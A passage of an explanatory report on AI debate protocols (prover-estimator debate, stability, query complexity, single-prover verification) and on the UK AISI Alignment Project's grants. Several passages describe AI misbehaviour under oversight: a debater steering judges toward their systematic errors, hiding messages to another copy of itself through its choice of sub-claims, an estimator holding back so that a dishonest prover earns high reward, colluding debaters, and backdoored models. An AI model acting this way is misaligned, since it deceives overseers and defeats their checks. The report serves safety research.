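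### Making Alice find the mistake

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues brought that shortcut back in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which Irving worked on at AISI. In the older game, Bob had to find Alice's mistake. In the new one, Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each of her sub-claims is to be true, and Alice, the prover, has to find a mistake in his estimates.

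The game goes like this:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's number is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into *q* sub-claims.
3. Bob says how likely the sub-claims are to be true, separately and in combination.
4. The computer uses Bob's new numbers to draw a random set of answers to the sub-claims, and works out what they imply for the claim that Alice split. If Bob's new numbers don't fit his old one, Alice earns a reward on average, provided that she called the direction correctly. If she called it wrongly, she pays.
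5. Alice picks one sub-claim on which to continue, and the game returns to step 2 with Bob's probability for that sub-claim.
6. After *d* rounds of splitting, a human judges the sub-claim that is left. Alice earns or loses according to how far Bob's number was from the verdict.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first number agrees with her answer. The stakes rise each round, so a debater who tells the truth throughout can recover early losses at the end.

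The factoring trick would have won the older game, but it earns Alice almost nothing in this one. She says that the number is prime and splits the possible factors into ten ranges, one of which contains a factor. Bob doesn't know which, so he gives each range a one-in-ten chance. Alice has to pick a range and say that he is wrong about it. She doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick an empty range, where Bob is off by only 0.1. If she splits that range into ten and tries again, he will be off by about 0.01.

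In code review, Bob is like a reviewer who can't find the bug but can tell which parts of a program look fragile and asks for tests. Alice has to supply enough tests that her code still looks sound even if Bob has some doubt about each one.

### How much doubt an argument can bear

Bob's new freedom lets him attack an honest Alice's true argument by lowering every probability slightly. Each number still looks reasonable, but together the changes may make her conclusion seem unlikely. The protocol therefore works for Alice only if her conclusion still holds under small doubts about the parts of her argument.

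Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability and measure it with a number ρ (rho). Suppose the chance of error in each sub-claim is at most ε, and the errors may occur in any combination. A way of splitting the claim is ρ-stable if the chance of a wrong conclusion is then at most ρε, so an argument with a lower ρ is less sensitive to errors in its sub-claims.

If the claim is that most of nine studies support a drug, and six do, Bob has to cast doubt on at least two of the six at once to overturn the majority. His most efficient method is to discard two of the six at random. Each then has a one-in-three chance of being discarded and the majority is always lost, so ρ is 3. If only five of the nine studies support the drug, discarding any one of them is enough, and ρ is 5. If the claim needs all nine to be sound, ρ is 9. In the paper's example, two thirds of a large body of research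 supports a drug, and ρ is 4.

These numbers determine whether Bob can gain by lying. Suppose six of the nine studies support the drug, and Alice correctly says that most do. There is one round of splitting, and the designers have set the stakes for ρ = 3, so the opening reward is 1/9, the stake on consistency is 1/3 and the stake on the human's verdict is 1. If Bob tells the truth, he loses 1/9, or about 0.111.

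Suppose instead that he says the claim has only a 10% chance of being true. Alice's opening reward shrinks to 0.011 on average, which is good for Bob. But he then has to say something about the nine studies:

- He can tell the truth about them. His new numbers imply that the claim is certainly true, which is 0.9 away from what he said before, and Alice collects a third of that, or 0.3.
- He can keep up the lie. To make the majority fail nine times in ten, he has to give each of the six good studies at least a 30% chance of being bad, on average. Alice picks one, the human finds it sound, and she collects 0.3.

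Either way Bob loses about 0.311, nearly three times what honesty would have cost him.

Now suppose the claim needs all nine studies, all nine are sound, and the stakes are the same. Bob can spread his 90% doubt evenly over the studies, giving each only a 10% chance of being bad. Alice collects 0.1 at the end and 0.011 at the start, so Bob loses 0.111, exactly what he would have lost by being honest. With ten studies, he would lose less by lying. The designers could raise the stakes to suit ρ = 9, but then the protocol would have no advantage over searching every branch of the argument.

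One bad step can ruin a mathematical proof, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters prove their mathematical sub-claims in Lean and use the debate protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence. They also argue that people should distrust any argument that depends very precisely on a long series of fuzzy human judgments. That seems right for drug trials, but it is less comforting in security work, where one overlooked vulnerability can make a system unsafe.

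### The theorem

The main theorem has two halves. In the first, Alice is honest. She has a stable way of splitting the claim and knows the answer to every sub-claim that might come up. She can then secure an average reward of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}$$

however Bob plays and however much computing power he has. With ρ = 3 and one round of splitting, this is the 1/9 from the example. The theorem allows a small fraction of questions on which these conditions fail.

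The other half limits what a dishonest Alice can earn. For any strategy she might use, there is a strategy for Bob that holds her average reward to at most

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where Bob can make η as small as he likes by spending more on computation. If Alice is right on 90% of questions, her ceiling in the example is 0.1 plus η. An Alice who is always right can get 0.111, so if η is below 0.011 she does better by telling the truth. This half needs no assumption about stability. An unstable argument simply fails to earn its reward, even when it is true.

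Stability also reduces the number of debates that training needs. If each claim splits into nine sub-claims, over four levels, the bottom level has 6,561 claims. If Bob chose a sub-claim at random at each level, he would find a single hidden flaw about once in 6,561 debates. In prover-estimator debate with ρ = 3, the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows like 3<sup>4</sup>, or 81.

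The bound on Bob's own work, however, grows in proportion to *q*2<sup>3*q*</sup>, because in the proof he keeps track of every possible combination of true and false sub-claims. The factor 2<sup>3*q*</sup> is 64 with two sub-claims and about 134 million with nine, and the bound also depends on the length of the question and the accuracy required. The theorem treats *q* as a constant, which is normal in complexity theory but doesn't help anyone who has to pay for the computation. A trained neural network might estimate the probabilities with far less computation, but the theorem doesn't show that it can.

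Alice must know the answers to her own sub-claims. Irving has explained that without this requirement, Alice could make almost any problem stable by rewriting it in terms of polynomials, which spread the same information over a huge number of sub-claims. She would have plenty of independent evidence but might not know whether any of it was true.

The first published version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities (how likely one sub-claim is given the others), while the proof needed the probability of each sub-claim alone. Lijie Chen of Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin found and fixed the error. They are now co-authors of the paper, and its corrected version is dated July 2026. Until the correction, the safety case sketch relied on a protocol whose published proof was invalid. The episode also supports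 the team's belief that it needed outside specialists.

### Why a famous theorem doesn't help

Complexity theorists studied how to check a powerful, untrusted machine long before anyone proposed AI debate. In an interactive proof, a single prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a claim is true. The best-known result, IP = PSPACE, is that a polynomial-time verifier can check any computation that uses polynomial memory, even one that takes exponential time. This requires only one prover, which raises the question of why AI safety would need a second.

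In *The need to relativise in debate*, a 2025 post in the sequence that Hilton collected, Irving and Simon Marshall argued that results about interactive proofs matter for AI safety only if they relativise, meaning they still hold when the computation can consult an oracle. An oracle is a black box that the parties can ask questions but can't look inside. In debate theory, it stands for a human judge, or for something like a web search or a camera.

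IP = PSPACE fails this test because its proof depends on the individual steps of the computation, which the verifier turns into arithmetic. For example, "*x* and *y*" becomes *x* × *y*, and "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*. These formulas give the right answers when *x* and *y* are 0 or 1, but the verifier can also put in other numbers, such as 5 and 7. A prover who lies about the computation has to defend the wrong polynomial, and two different polynomials agree in very few places. If their degree is at most 100 and the verifier picks one of a million points at random, it misses the lie at most one time in 10,000.

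Human judgment has no such formula. A verifier can ask a person whether paragraph 12 of a contract is misleading, but nobody can say what the answer would be halfway between two paragraphs. The problem is not limited to this method of proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that when a computation includes a black box, IP = PSPACE is false, and so is the PCP theorem, which says that a verifier can test a suitably encoded solution by reading three bits of it.

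For example, suppose a prover claims that a human would approve every one of 2<sup>40</sup> paragraphs (about a trillion), and this is true of all but one. If the verifier can ask a human about only 1,000 of them, the chance of hitting the bad one is about one in a billion. The prover's statements don't help much, because a liar can say whatever an honest prover would have said if all the paragraphs were fine. A computer with enough time could go through the whole list, even with little memory.

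With a second debater, Bob, the human verifier needs only one question. Bob names the bad paragraph, and the human reads it. This is the theoretical reason for having two AI systems argue instead of using one. But Bob still has to find the paragraph, and if he can't search a trillion paragraphs, the problem of obfuscated arguments returns.

Requiring results to relativise keeps researchers from relying on theorems that treat human judgment as known code, but the requirement may be too strict. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) proved that any protocol which treats human judgment purely as a black box needs at least on the order of ρ<sup>*d*</sup> questions to find a flawed sub-claim. They conclude that further progress will require some assumption about what human judgment is like. People aren't arbitrary black boxes, and a theory that assumes nothing about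 them can't use whatever regularities their judgments have. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses only a single prover for some computations that consult an oracle.

### When the judge is wrong

All these theorems define truth as the human's answer, so a protocol can satisfy every condition and still reward falsehoods if people misjudge the sub-claims.

Irving's 2025 post on systematic human errors addresses mistakes that human judges have in common. Random mistakes do little harm. If five people judge a question and each independently has a 10% chance of getting it wrong, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. But if all five have the same misconception, asking more people who share it doesn't help.

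Even rare errors of this kind can do damage, because debaters don't choose questions at random. In prover-estimator debate, Alice decides how to split the claim and which part to pursue. If human judges are wrong about 1% of questions, she has an incentive to steer the debate toward those questions. Bob is also trained on human verdicts, so he may learn to predict the mistakes instead of resisting them.

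Stability gives partial protection. If six of nine studies support a drug, it takes two mistaken judgments to overturn the majority. Stability doesn't help when the same misconception affects most of the studies, such as a statistical error that everyone in the field makes. Irving wants debates to report their own uncertainty in such cases, but that is still only an aim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic error among the problems they want a better protocol to handle.

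They also want to stop debaters from hiding information in the sub-claims. Pfau and Irving designed unexploitable search to solve this kind of problem, and prover-estimator debate gives Alice many free choices to exploit. Suppose that any nine of 20 good papers would support her claim equally well. She could choose them in 167,960 ways, enough to encode about 17 bits of information. She could use the choice to pass a message to another copy of herself, or to draw attention to some papers and away from others, and every sub-claim would still be true. The reward in the theorem depends only on Bob's probabilities and the human's verdict, so it doesn't penalize her for this.

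### Getting to the good equilibrium

The theorems describe where training should end up, but a common objection is that training may never get there. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore calls for exploration guarantees as well as a debate protocol.

The theorem describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice chooses her strategy first, knowing that Bob will see it and respond as well as he can. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that in any such equilibrium, even an approximate one, Alice answers fewer than 5ε of the questions wrongly. If ε is 1%, she is wrong less than 5% of the time, but the conditions are strict. In the drug example, stability and Alice's knowledge of the sub-claims may each fail on at most one question in 900.

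Bob has to go second because the proof constructs him from Alice. It starts him with equal probabilities for everything, looks for a way Alice could tell his probabilities from the true ones, corrects them, and repeats. After a limited number of corrections, Alice can no longer tell the difference. But each correction uses the true answers, which nobody can get without exponential computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that the procedure can't be run. They have shown that a good Bob exists and isn't too large, but a developer has to hope that ordinary training finds him.

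They advise updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she learns only from debates against a Bob who has caught up with her. They also say a developer can check whether training has worked by watching Alice's average reward, which falls below a known level if she has no honest way to win. This check is weaker than it sounds, because the ceiling on a dishonest Alice's reward assumes that Bob responds well. If Bob has stopped improving or is holding back, Alice may earn a high reward with false answers, and the developer will see nothing wrong.

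In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that a Go program trained to beat one opponent of fixed strength soon learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses, and then loses horribly to a strong player. He was once a fairly good amateur Go player, and found that playing too many games against weak players made him worse.

A later protocol, designed by Li and colleagues, removes some of the difficulty. Under it, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds for every individual question, whereas the prover-estimator theorem is about averages. They expect this to make training much more stable, although training still has to find the honest strategy.

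Irving doesn't claim that a good equilibrium is enough. He hopes that a model which starts close enough to good behaviour will be drawn further towards it, and fears that one which starts too far away will cheat more and more. He also describes a third possibility, in which the algorithm has no good equilibrium and enough training ends in disaster wherever the model starts. Theory is most useful in this third case, because it can reveal such an algorithm on paper. He thinks experiments can't yet do this, because today's models lose accuracy within a few turns of arguing back and forth, whereas people can debate for hours.

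Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, is much less hopeful about the whole enterprise. He and Irving debated for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. *Transcript*, by the LessWrong user gustaf (2026), records that they began by taking turns to state beliefs the other might reject, using the height of a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the alignment of superhuman AI, to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions", and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

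A correct proof can't settle that dispute, since a company would still have to adopt the protocol and pay for the extra training. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the alignment methods that work may be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't, perhaps by a factor of two to ten, and that companies in an all-out race would find it hard to switch. He thinks even a little government pressure to coordinate could make the difference in that situation.

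## The Alignment Project: money, selection and priorities

The alignment team's plan relied on specialists who had never worked on alignment, and few of them could start without a grant. On 30 July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project to provide those grants. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund at over £15 million. Researchers could get grants of up to £1 million and a share of up to £5 million in free cloud computing from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Companies that wanted to sell alignment tools could get venture capital.

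### Where the £27 million came from

AISI led the project, and nine other organisations backed it at the start. Four were public or largely public bodies: the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, UK Research and Innovation, and ARIA, a British agency for speculative research. The others were AWS, Anthropic, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund.

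On 19 February 2026, AISI announced its first 60 grants and another £12 million in funding, bringing the total to £27 million (*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). The new backers were OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the new money and about a fifth of the total. The announcement has no separate figure for Microsoft or Anthropic.

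The founders of Resolution, the nonprofit that Irving and several colleagues left to start, put the Alignment Project at £30 million. They may be rounding up, since AISI's website *The Alignment Project* gives the sum as "over £27 million".

If £27 million went to 60 projects, the average grant was about £450,000. The average in cash may be lower, because AISI didn't say how much of the total was computing credit. If the total includes all £5 million from AWS, the cash average was about £367,000.

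The later money made the round much larger. At £450,000 each, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects. OpenAI's contribution alone would cover about 12.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so at most 7.5% of applications were funded. The winners came from eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*.

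The first stage of applying was easy enough that a mathematician who had never heard of debate could have completed it in a day or two. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, AISI asked for an expression of interest with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what the project would deliver and when, and 200 on the budget. Applicants also listed up to five pieces of earlier work.

Universities, nonprofits, companies and independent researchers anywhere in the world could apply, subject to conditions set out in AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation for the length of the grant. This ruled out most doctoral students as lead applicants, though they could work on a project. AISI would usually pair independent researchers with an organisation that could receive the money for them. Companies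 could be offered investment in exchange for shares, and a company that had already received more than £315,000 in certain public subsidies over three years might not qualify for a grant.

Selection had two stages. In the first, experts whom AISI had assigned to work with applicants, called research sponsors, judged the expressions of interest. Each sponsor then helped shortlisted applicants write a full proposal. In the second stage, a separate panel assessed the proposals and a selection board made the final decisions. AISI kept the sponsors off the panel to avoid "advocacy bias", since someone who has spent weeks improving a proposal will probably want it to win.

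This arrangement gave the sponsors more influence than the order of the stages suggests. They cut the field from over 800 to 101, rejecting about seven applicants in eight on the basis of some 1,200 words each. The panel and the board then approved about six in ten of the rest. AISI's *How to apply* allowed only a week for the first stage, with applications closing on 10 September 2025 and results due on 17 September. Applicants rejected at this stage got no individual feedback.

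Proposals had to meet five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, and whether the team and its resources were likely to deliver the work. AISI told applicants that it had no preference between theory and experiment, or between immediate and long-term benefits. Actionability still seems harder for pure theory to show, because AISI wanted "clear, tangible outputs" and a route to practical use, and a theorem about debates that consult an oracle has no obvious users.

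AISI invited applications from people who were only starting to explore alignment, and said that the problem needed researchers who "may have never considered this topic before". But it also told career changers that they were less likely to succeed without evidence of research they had already delivered, and it refused to pay for training because it said teams should already have the skills they needed. In practice, it wanted people who were new to alignment but experienced at something else. That is reasonable for a fund that hopes for results within a year or two, but it meant that grantees had to learn from their sponsors and in their own time.

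### Short grants for slow work

AISI expected most projects to last between six months and two years, with one year as the default. For projects it paid for directly, it recommended only four to six months. This may be because the British government's financial year ends on 31 March, a little over four months after the last planned decision date.

At an information session in August, applicants pointed out that a university can't hire a postdoctoral researcher that quickly. AISI replied that applicants could build recruitment into the timetable and, if necessary, start as late as March 2026. AISI announced the awards three months after it had planned to tell applicants the results, though some may have heard earlier.

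Even a year is short for theoretical research. The corrected theorem for prover-estimator debate came out the year after the original. A researcher on a six-month grant might find such an error and run out of money before fixing it.

The terms were also strict, as government grant terms often are. AISI paid monthly in arrears, after grantees had reported on agreed milestones, and would pay in advance only in exceptional cases. If the lead researcher moved to another university, the agreement ended. Grantees owned whatever they invented, but gave the Alignment Project a free licence to use it and to pass that right on to others.

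### Alignment problems for people in other fields

*The Alignment Project Research Agenda* lists eleven research areas:

- information theory and cryptography
- computational complexity theory
- economic theory and game theory
- probabilistic methods
- learning theory
- evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning
- cognitive science
- interpretability
- benchmark design and evaluation
- methods for post-training and elicitation
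- AI control

In the introduction to *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the institute said it had deliberately picked areas that AI safety researchers underrate. It suggested that readers go straight to their own field, and said it would also consider good proposals on problems it hadn't listed.

The questions for complexity theorists show how AISI did the translation. One concerns the proof for prover-estimator debate, in which the procedure that constructs the estimator takes exponential time. AISI asked them to prove that exponential time is unavoidable or show that it isn't, and then to look for natural assumptions under which a faster procedure would work. Either answer would be a theorem that a researcher could publish without having an opinion on whether AI is dangerous.

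Engineers can use error correction to build a reliable computer from unreliable parts, by repeating each step and taking the majority result. AISI also asked whether a similar method could make an unstable argument in ordinary language stable enough for prover-estimator debate.

Any such method depends on the errors being independent, which AISI listed as a separate problem. An AI trying to win a debate could gain by citing ten studies that share the same faulty data and presenting them as independent. Complexity theorists can study what form of independence the proofs need, and experimenters can check whether evidence in engineering or medicine has it.

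AISI also wanted ways to stop a model from using its free choice among good answers for purposes of its own, a problem Pfau and Irving call exploitable search. Filtering answers with a hash function, which turns any text into a scrambled number, would not solve this. Accepting only answers whose number ends in, say, three zeros would rule out 999 texts in every 1,000, but the model could keep the substance of its chosen answer and reword it about a thousand times until the number came out right. A better restriction would limit what the answer recommends, but it isn't clear how to write one.

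A question about backdoors was closer to existing problems in computer science. A backdoor makes a model behave badly on a secret trigger and normally everywhere else. If a defender can learn a clean copy of the model from examples, the model and the copy will disagree on the trigger, so the defender can catch it. AISI asked for a natural class of functions that a defender can protect efficiently but can't learn efficiently. This matters because large neural networks are probably too complicated to learn efficiently from examples.

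The more experimental questions often concerned the same protocols. Nobody had yet tried prover-estimator debate on real models, so AISI asked for someone to build it. It also wanted experiments on cross-examination between people, which are hard to design because a researcher can't restore a human debater to an earlier state of mind. It asked for benchmarks that test AI on tasks without a single checkable answer, such as giving research advice.

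### How much went to scalable oversight

*The Alignment Project by UK AISI* acknowledges that many of the alignment questions are about scalable oversight or debate, the team's own subject. It explains that the level of detail reflects what AISI's researchers and their collaborators had worked on so far, and asks readers not to treat it as a ranking. Applicants may have done so anyway, since it is easier to write a proposal about a problem that comes with sub-problems and a reading list.

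The grants look more varied than the questions. AISI chose three projects to show the range:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, including what to let a system remember.
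- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose end point follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model comes out.

Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* lists two more projects. Ben Van Roy is working on a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. John Duchi, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, is studying what data an AI system needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

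LawZero's project is close to scalable oversight, because it has a proposer and a checker, much as debate does. Duchi's project overlaps with scalable oversight, since oversight depends on what people tell the system. Bergemann and Morris might also contribute to it, because cross-examination already relies on controlling what an AI remembers. The other two projects deal with training and its failures.

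Five examples, with one clear case and two partial ones, are too few to support an estimate across 60 grants, particularly since AISI picked three of the five for their variety. The announcement also doesn't break down the money by subject. It describes grants spread over mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields, so scalable oversight probably made up a smaller share of the grants than of the published questions.

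### Whether company money shaped the choices

OpenAI and Anthropic build the kind of systems that the grantees are trying to make safe, and a company might prefer research that makes its own approach look good. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not create a new selection process or influence the existing one, and only allowed AISI to fund more projects that had already been through review.

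The timing supports this. OpenAI joined publicly in February 2026, months after the deadline for full proposals, so its money can hardly have affected who applied or what they proposed. Its stated reasons for joining also suggest that it wasn't pursuing its own interests. It said it wanted outsiders to pursue ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organization’s roadmap", in case today's leading methods stop working as AI improves.

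But the rules gave funders room to influence the results. AISI told applicants that each coalition member could review and score proposals by its own criteria. At least one funder restricted its money. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) reported that the Canadian institute was giving up to $1 million specifically for Canadian research. Funders other than AISI could also set their own terms in the grant agreement, and AISI said that restrictions on publication would depend partly on the funder.

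A funder can influence which projects are supported without having a veto. Suppose a company reads 100 good proposals and pays for the dozen it likes best. The panel can then spend its own money on others, so more projects are funded, but the overall selection is tilted towards the company's preferences. Nothing in OpenAI's account or AISI's suggests that this happened. A record of which funder paid for each project, alongside the panel's scores, would be much better evidence than either side's assurances.

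Some of the project's advisers also had ties to the companies. On its website, AISI said the seven advisers would "guide the direction and research focus". Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that one of them, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, sits on OpenAI's board. Another, Sydney Levine, was a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. Bengio was an adviser too, and the project's grant to his nonprofit, LawZero, was bound to attract questions. The published procedure gives advisers no vote on individual proposals, and AISI said it would take conflicts of interest into account from the first stage.

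Industry probably influenced the fund more through ideas than through money. Irving brought the idea of debate with him from the companies. His team at AISI then wrote many of the questions for applicants, and AISI's sponsors decided which answers looked relevant. All of this was in place before OpenAI contributed anything. This doesn't mean the questions served the companies' interests, and OpenAI argued that its own safety researchers have no particular advantage in much of this theoretical work.

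### Compared with other funds

AISI had two smaller grant schemes, but neither would have done the same job as the Alignment Project. It announced the Systemic AI Safety Grants at the Seoul AI summit, before it had an alignment team. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) said the scheme was about helping society cope with AI, not about the safety of the models themselves. A typical concern was what happens to hospitals, transport or financial markets that come to depend on AI. AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 awards of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million altogether. *AI Safety Institute*, a notice from C2D3, a data science centre at Cambridge, said these grants would last 12 months and mentioned plans for larger ones later.

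The Challenge Fund came next, soon after the institute changed its name. Turner's *UK Gov Launches £5M Challenge Fund to Strengthen AI Security* described a £5 million programme that emphasised national security and misuse. Alignment was only one of its four areas. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists the others as safeguards, control and societal resilience. AISI encouraged unsuccessful applicants to either scheme to apply to the Alignment Project.

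| Scheme | Total | Size of each grant | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | up to £4 million | up to £200,000 | how society copes with AI |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 | safeguards, control, alignment, societal resilience |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million | alignment and control |

The Alignment Project was also large compared with private giving. Transformer counted about $12 million in 2024 grants for technical alignment and oversight from Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest philanthropic funder. The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million, three times as much. The comparison is inexact because some of the project's grants cover two years and part of its money came from philanthropies.

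An industry-linked scheme, the AI Safety Fund, was smaller and had different aims. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, reported just over $5 million for 11 projects in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The projects came from calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content. These calls were mostly about finding or preventing particular kinds of harm, so little of the money would have gone to complexity theorists.

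The British state was spending more on alignment through ARIA, whose Safeguarded AI programme had £59 million, more than twice as much as the Alignment Project. The difference in approach may matter more than the difference in size. ARIA's programme seeks mathematical guarantees for advanced AI, while AISI spread its money over dozens of teams with different ideas because its researchers doubted that any single approach would succeed.

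### A second round that did not open

When AISI announced the first grants in February 2026, it said that applications for the next round would open that summer. A month later, AISI's *Our priority research areas* page still said this. By August, AISI had changed the notice to say that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It expected to offer other academic grants, but the page gave no budget, dates or subjects for them.

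AISI didn't explain the change on that page. Irving and several of his colleagues had left in June, which could explain it, because a second round would have needed experienced people to judge proposals and advise applicants. A shortage of money or a change in priorities could also explain it.

The effect on researchers was the same. AISI had invited unsuccessful applicants to revise their proposals and apply again in a later round, and 41 of them had already been shortlisted. Funding all 41 at the average grant would have cost about £18 million. The 60 successful teams, most of which could expect about a year of support, had no second round to apply to either.

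## What complexity theorists and cryptographers have produced

By the end of October 2026, eight months after AISI announced its grants, at least two papers on proof systems had acknowledged funding from the Alignment Project. Both came from a group around Yael Tauman Kalai, an MIT cryptographer who helped invent a standard method for checking a computation that someone else has run. Other complexity theorists worked on debate that year, in papers that don't mention the fund, and they too studied how little work a weak judge can do and still catch a lie.

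### How much of a debate the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits of a debate that a judge must look at to reach the right verdict. Four of the six authors worked at Google DeepMind or AISI. The other two, Ilan Newman of the University of Haifa and Mario Szegedy of Rutgers University, are complexity theorists, and Szegedy helped prove the PCP theorem. The paper dates from February 2026, the month AISI announced its grants, and has no funding acknowledgment.

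They treat a computation as a circuit, a network of simple steps called gates. Each gate takes one or two bits and produces one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her record or gives the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's number and then three bits of Alice's record, that gate's output and its two inputs. If the circuit has a million gates, Bob's number takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits. With *s* gates the total is log<sub>2</sub> *s* + 3.

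The same method can shorten the judge's own work. Suppose the rules of a debate require the judge to do a long calculation on the whole transcript before naming a winner. Alice can write out that calculation too, and Bob can point to a step that he thinks is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that

$$\mathsf{PSPACE/poly} = \{ f : DQC(f) \leq O(\log n) \}.$$

*DQC*(*f*), the debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits that a judge must read to decide *f* on an input of *n* bits. The "/poly" means that the judge may use a fixed advice string for each input length, provided the string's length is at most polynomial in *n*. So for anything that an efficient debate can settle, the judge only needs to read a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of *n*.

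No judge can do much better, because a judge who reads *k* bits, choosing each one based on those already read, can reach fewer than 2<sup>*k*</sup> different positions. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, *k* must be at least log<sub>2</sub> *n*. Choosing positions at random saves the judge about three bits at most.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues write in their conclusion that an input of a million bits needs only about 20 queries, however hard the problem is. That is too optimistic, because 20 is the minimum for any question that depends on every bit. The gate-checking method would need 43 queries for a circuit with 10<sup>12</sup> gates and 63 for one with 10<sup>18</sup>. These numbers are still tiny. The more important limitations are that the theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power and that a "query" reads one bit of a transcript, which is much easier than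 deciding whether a paragraph is misleading. The researchers list human judgment and debaters with limited computing power among their open problems.

They also found a link between debate queries and an old question about circuits. Proving that a problem in NP needs at least log<sub>2</sub> *n* + 6 queries would also prove that it needs at least 8*n* gates. The best bound proved so far for an explicit problem of this kind is about 5*n*. A complexity theorist with no interest in AI could therefore want to study debate queries.

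### One AI and no honest opponent

Debate relies on one of the two AI systems arguing for the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, published in July 2026, Liyan Chen, Kalai and Zoe Xi of MIT tried to do without that assumption. They object that debate also needs the two models to be equally able and properly motivated. If two copies of a model are both motivated to deceive the judge, the judge learns nothing when one fails to object to the other's claims. The paper credits the Alignment Project, and Xi also had a fellowship from the technology company Akamai.

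With only one AI, a verifier can easily miss a single false answer among a trillion. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already proved that no efficient single-prover method works for every computation that consults an oracle. Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore limit themselves to computations they call ε-robust, meaning that the result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. To pass off a false result, an AI must then falsify more than that fraction of the answers, and random spot checks will probably find a false one.

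Suppose an AI reports that an expert would approve at least half of 10,000 customer replies, when the expert would approve only 40%. The AI has to lie about at least 1,000 replies. If the verifier picks 20 replies at random and asks the expert about them, it has about a 12% chance of missing every lie. With 60 replies, that chance falls to about 1 in 550.

This works only if the AI has settled on its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. The fastest version of the protocol ensures this with a hash tree, a short fingerprint of a long list:

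1. The AI runs the whole computation, records every question to the oracle with its answer, and sends the verifier the fingerprint of the record.
2. It proves, by an established cryptographic method, that it knows a record with this fingerprint that leads to the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The AI reveals them and shows that they match the fingerprint.
4. The verifier puts those questions to the oracle and accepts only if every answer agrees.

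A cheat with enough computing power could find two records with the same fingerprint. Chen, Kalai and Xi also give a version that can't be fooled even with unlimited computing power, but it requires more work from the verifier, especially when later questions depend on earlier answers. If the computation has *d* layers of such questions, the number of oracle queries grows roughly like *d*/ε instead of 1/ε.

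A third protocol needs only one oracle query and no robustness, but the oracle has to be a low-degree polynomial. The paper suggests that the oracle might represent a database, since any database can be extended to such a polynomial by a standard method. Somebody would then have to compute the polynomial's values at points that match no entry in the database. No such polynomial is known for human judgment, so the protocol might help with checking facts against records but not with reviewing an essay.

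Chen, Kalai and Xi defend robustness much as the alignment team defended stability. They add that people might make a task robust by rephrasing each question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

The paper's opening example, a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct, shows how hard this could be. If a contract has 10,000 passages, changing a single answer changes the result. If the verifier asks five people about each passage, the AI has to lie about three answers, but that is three out of 50,000, and random spot checks will almost certainly miss them. Asking more people about each passage doesn't help, because the total number of answers grows just as fast as the number of lies needed. A cleverer kind of redundancy might work, but the paper leaves that as an open problem.

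### Asking the AI again from a saved state

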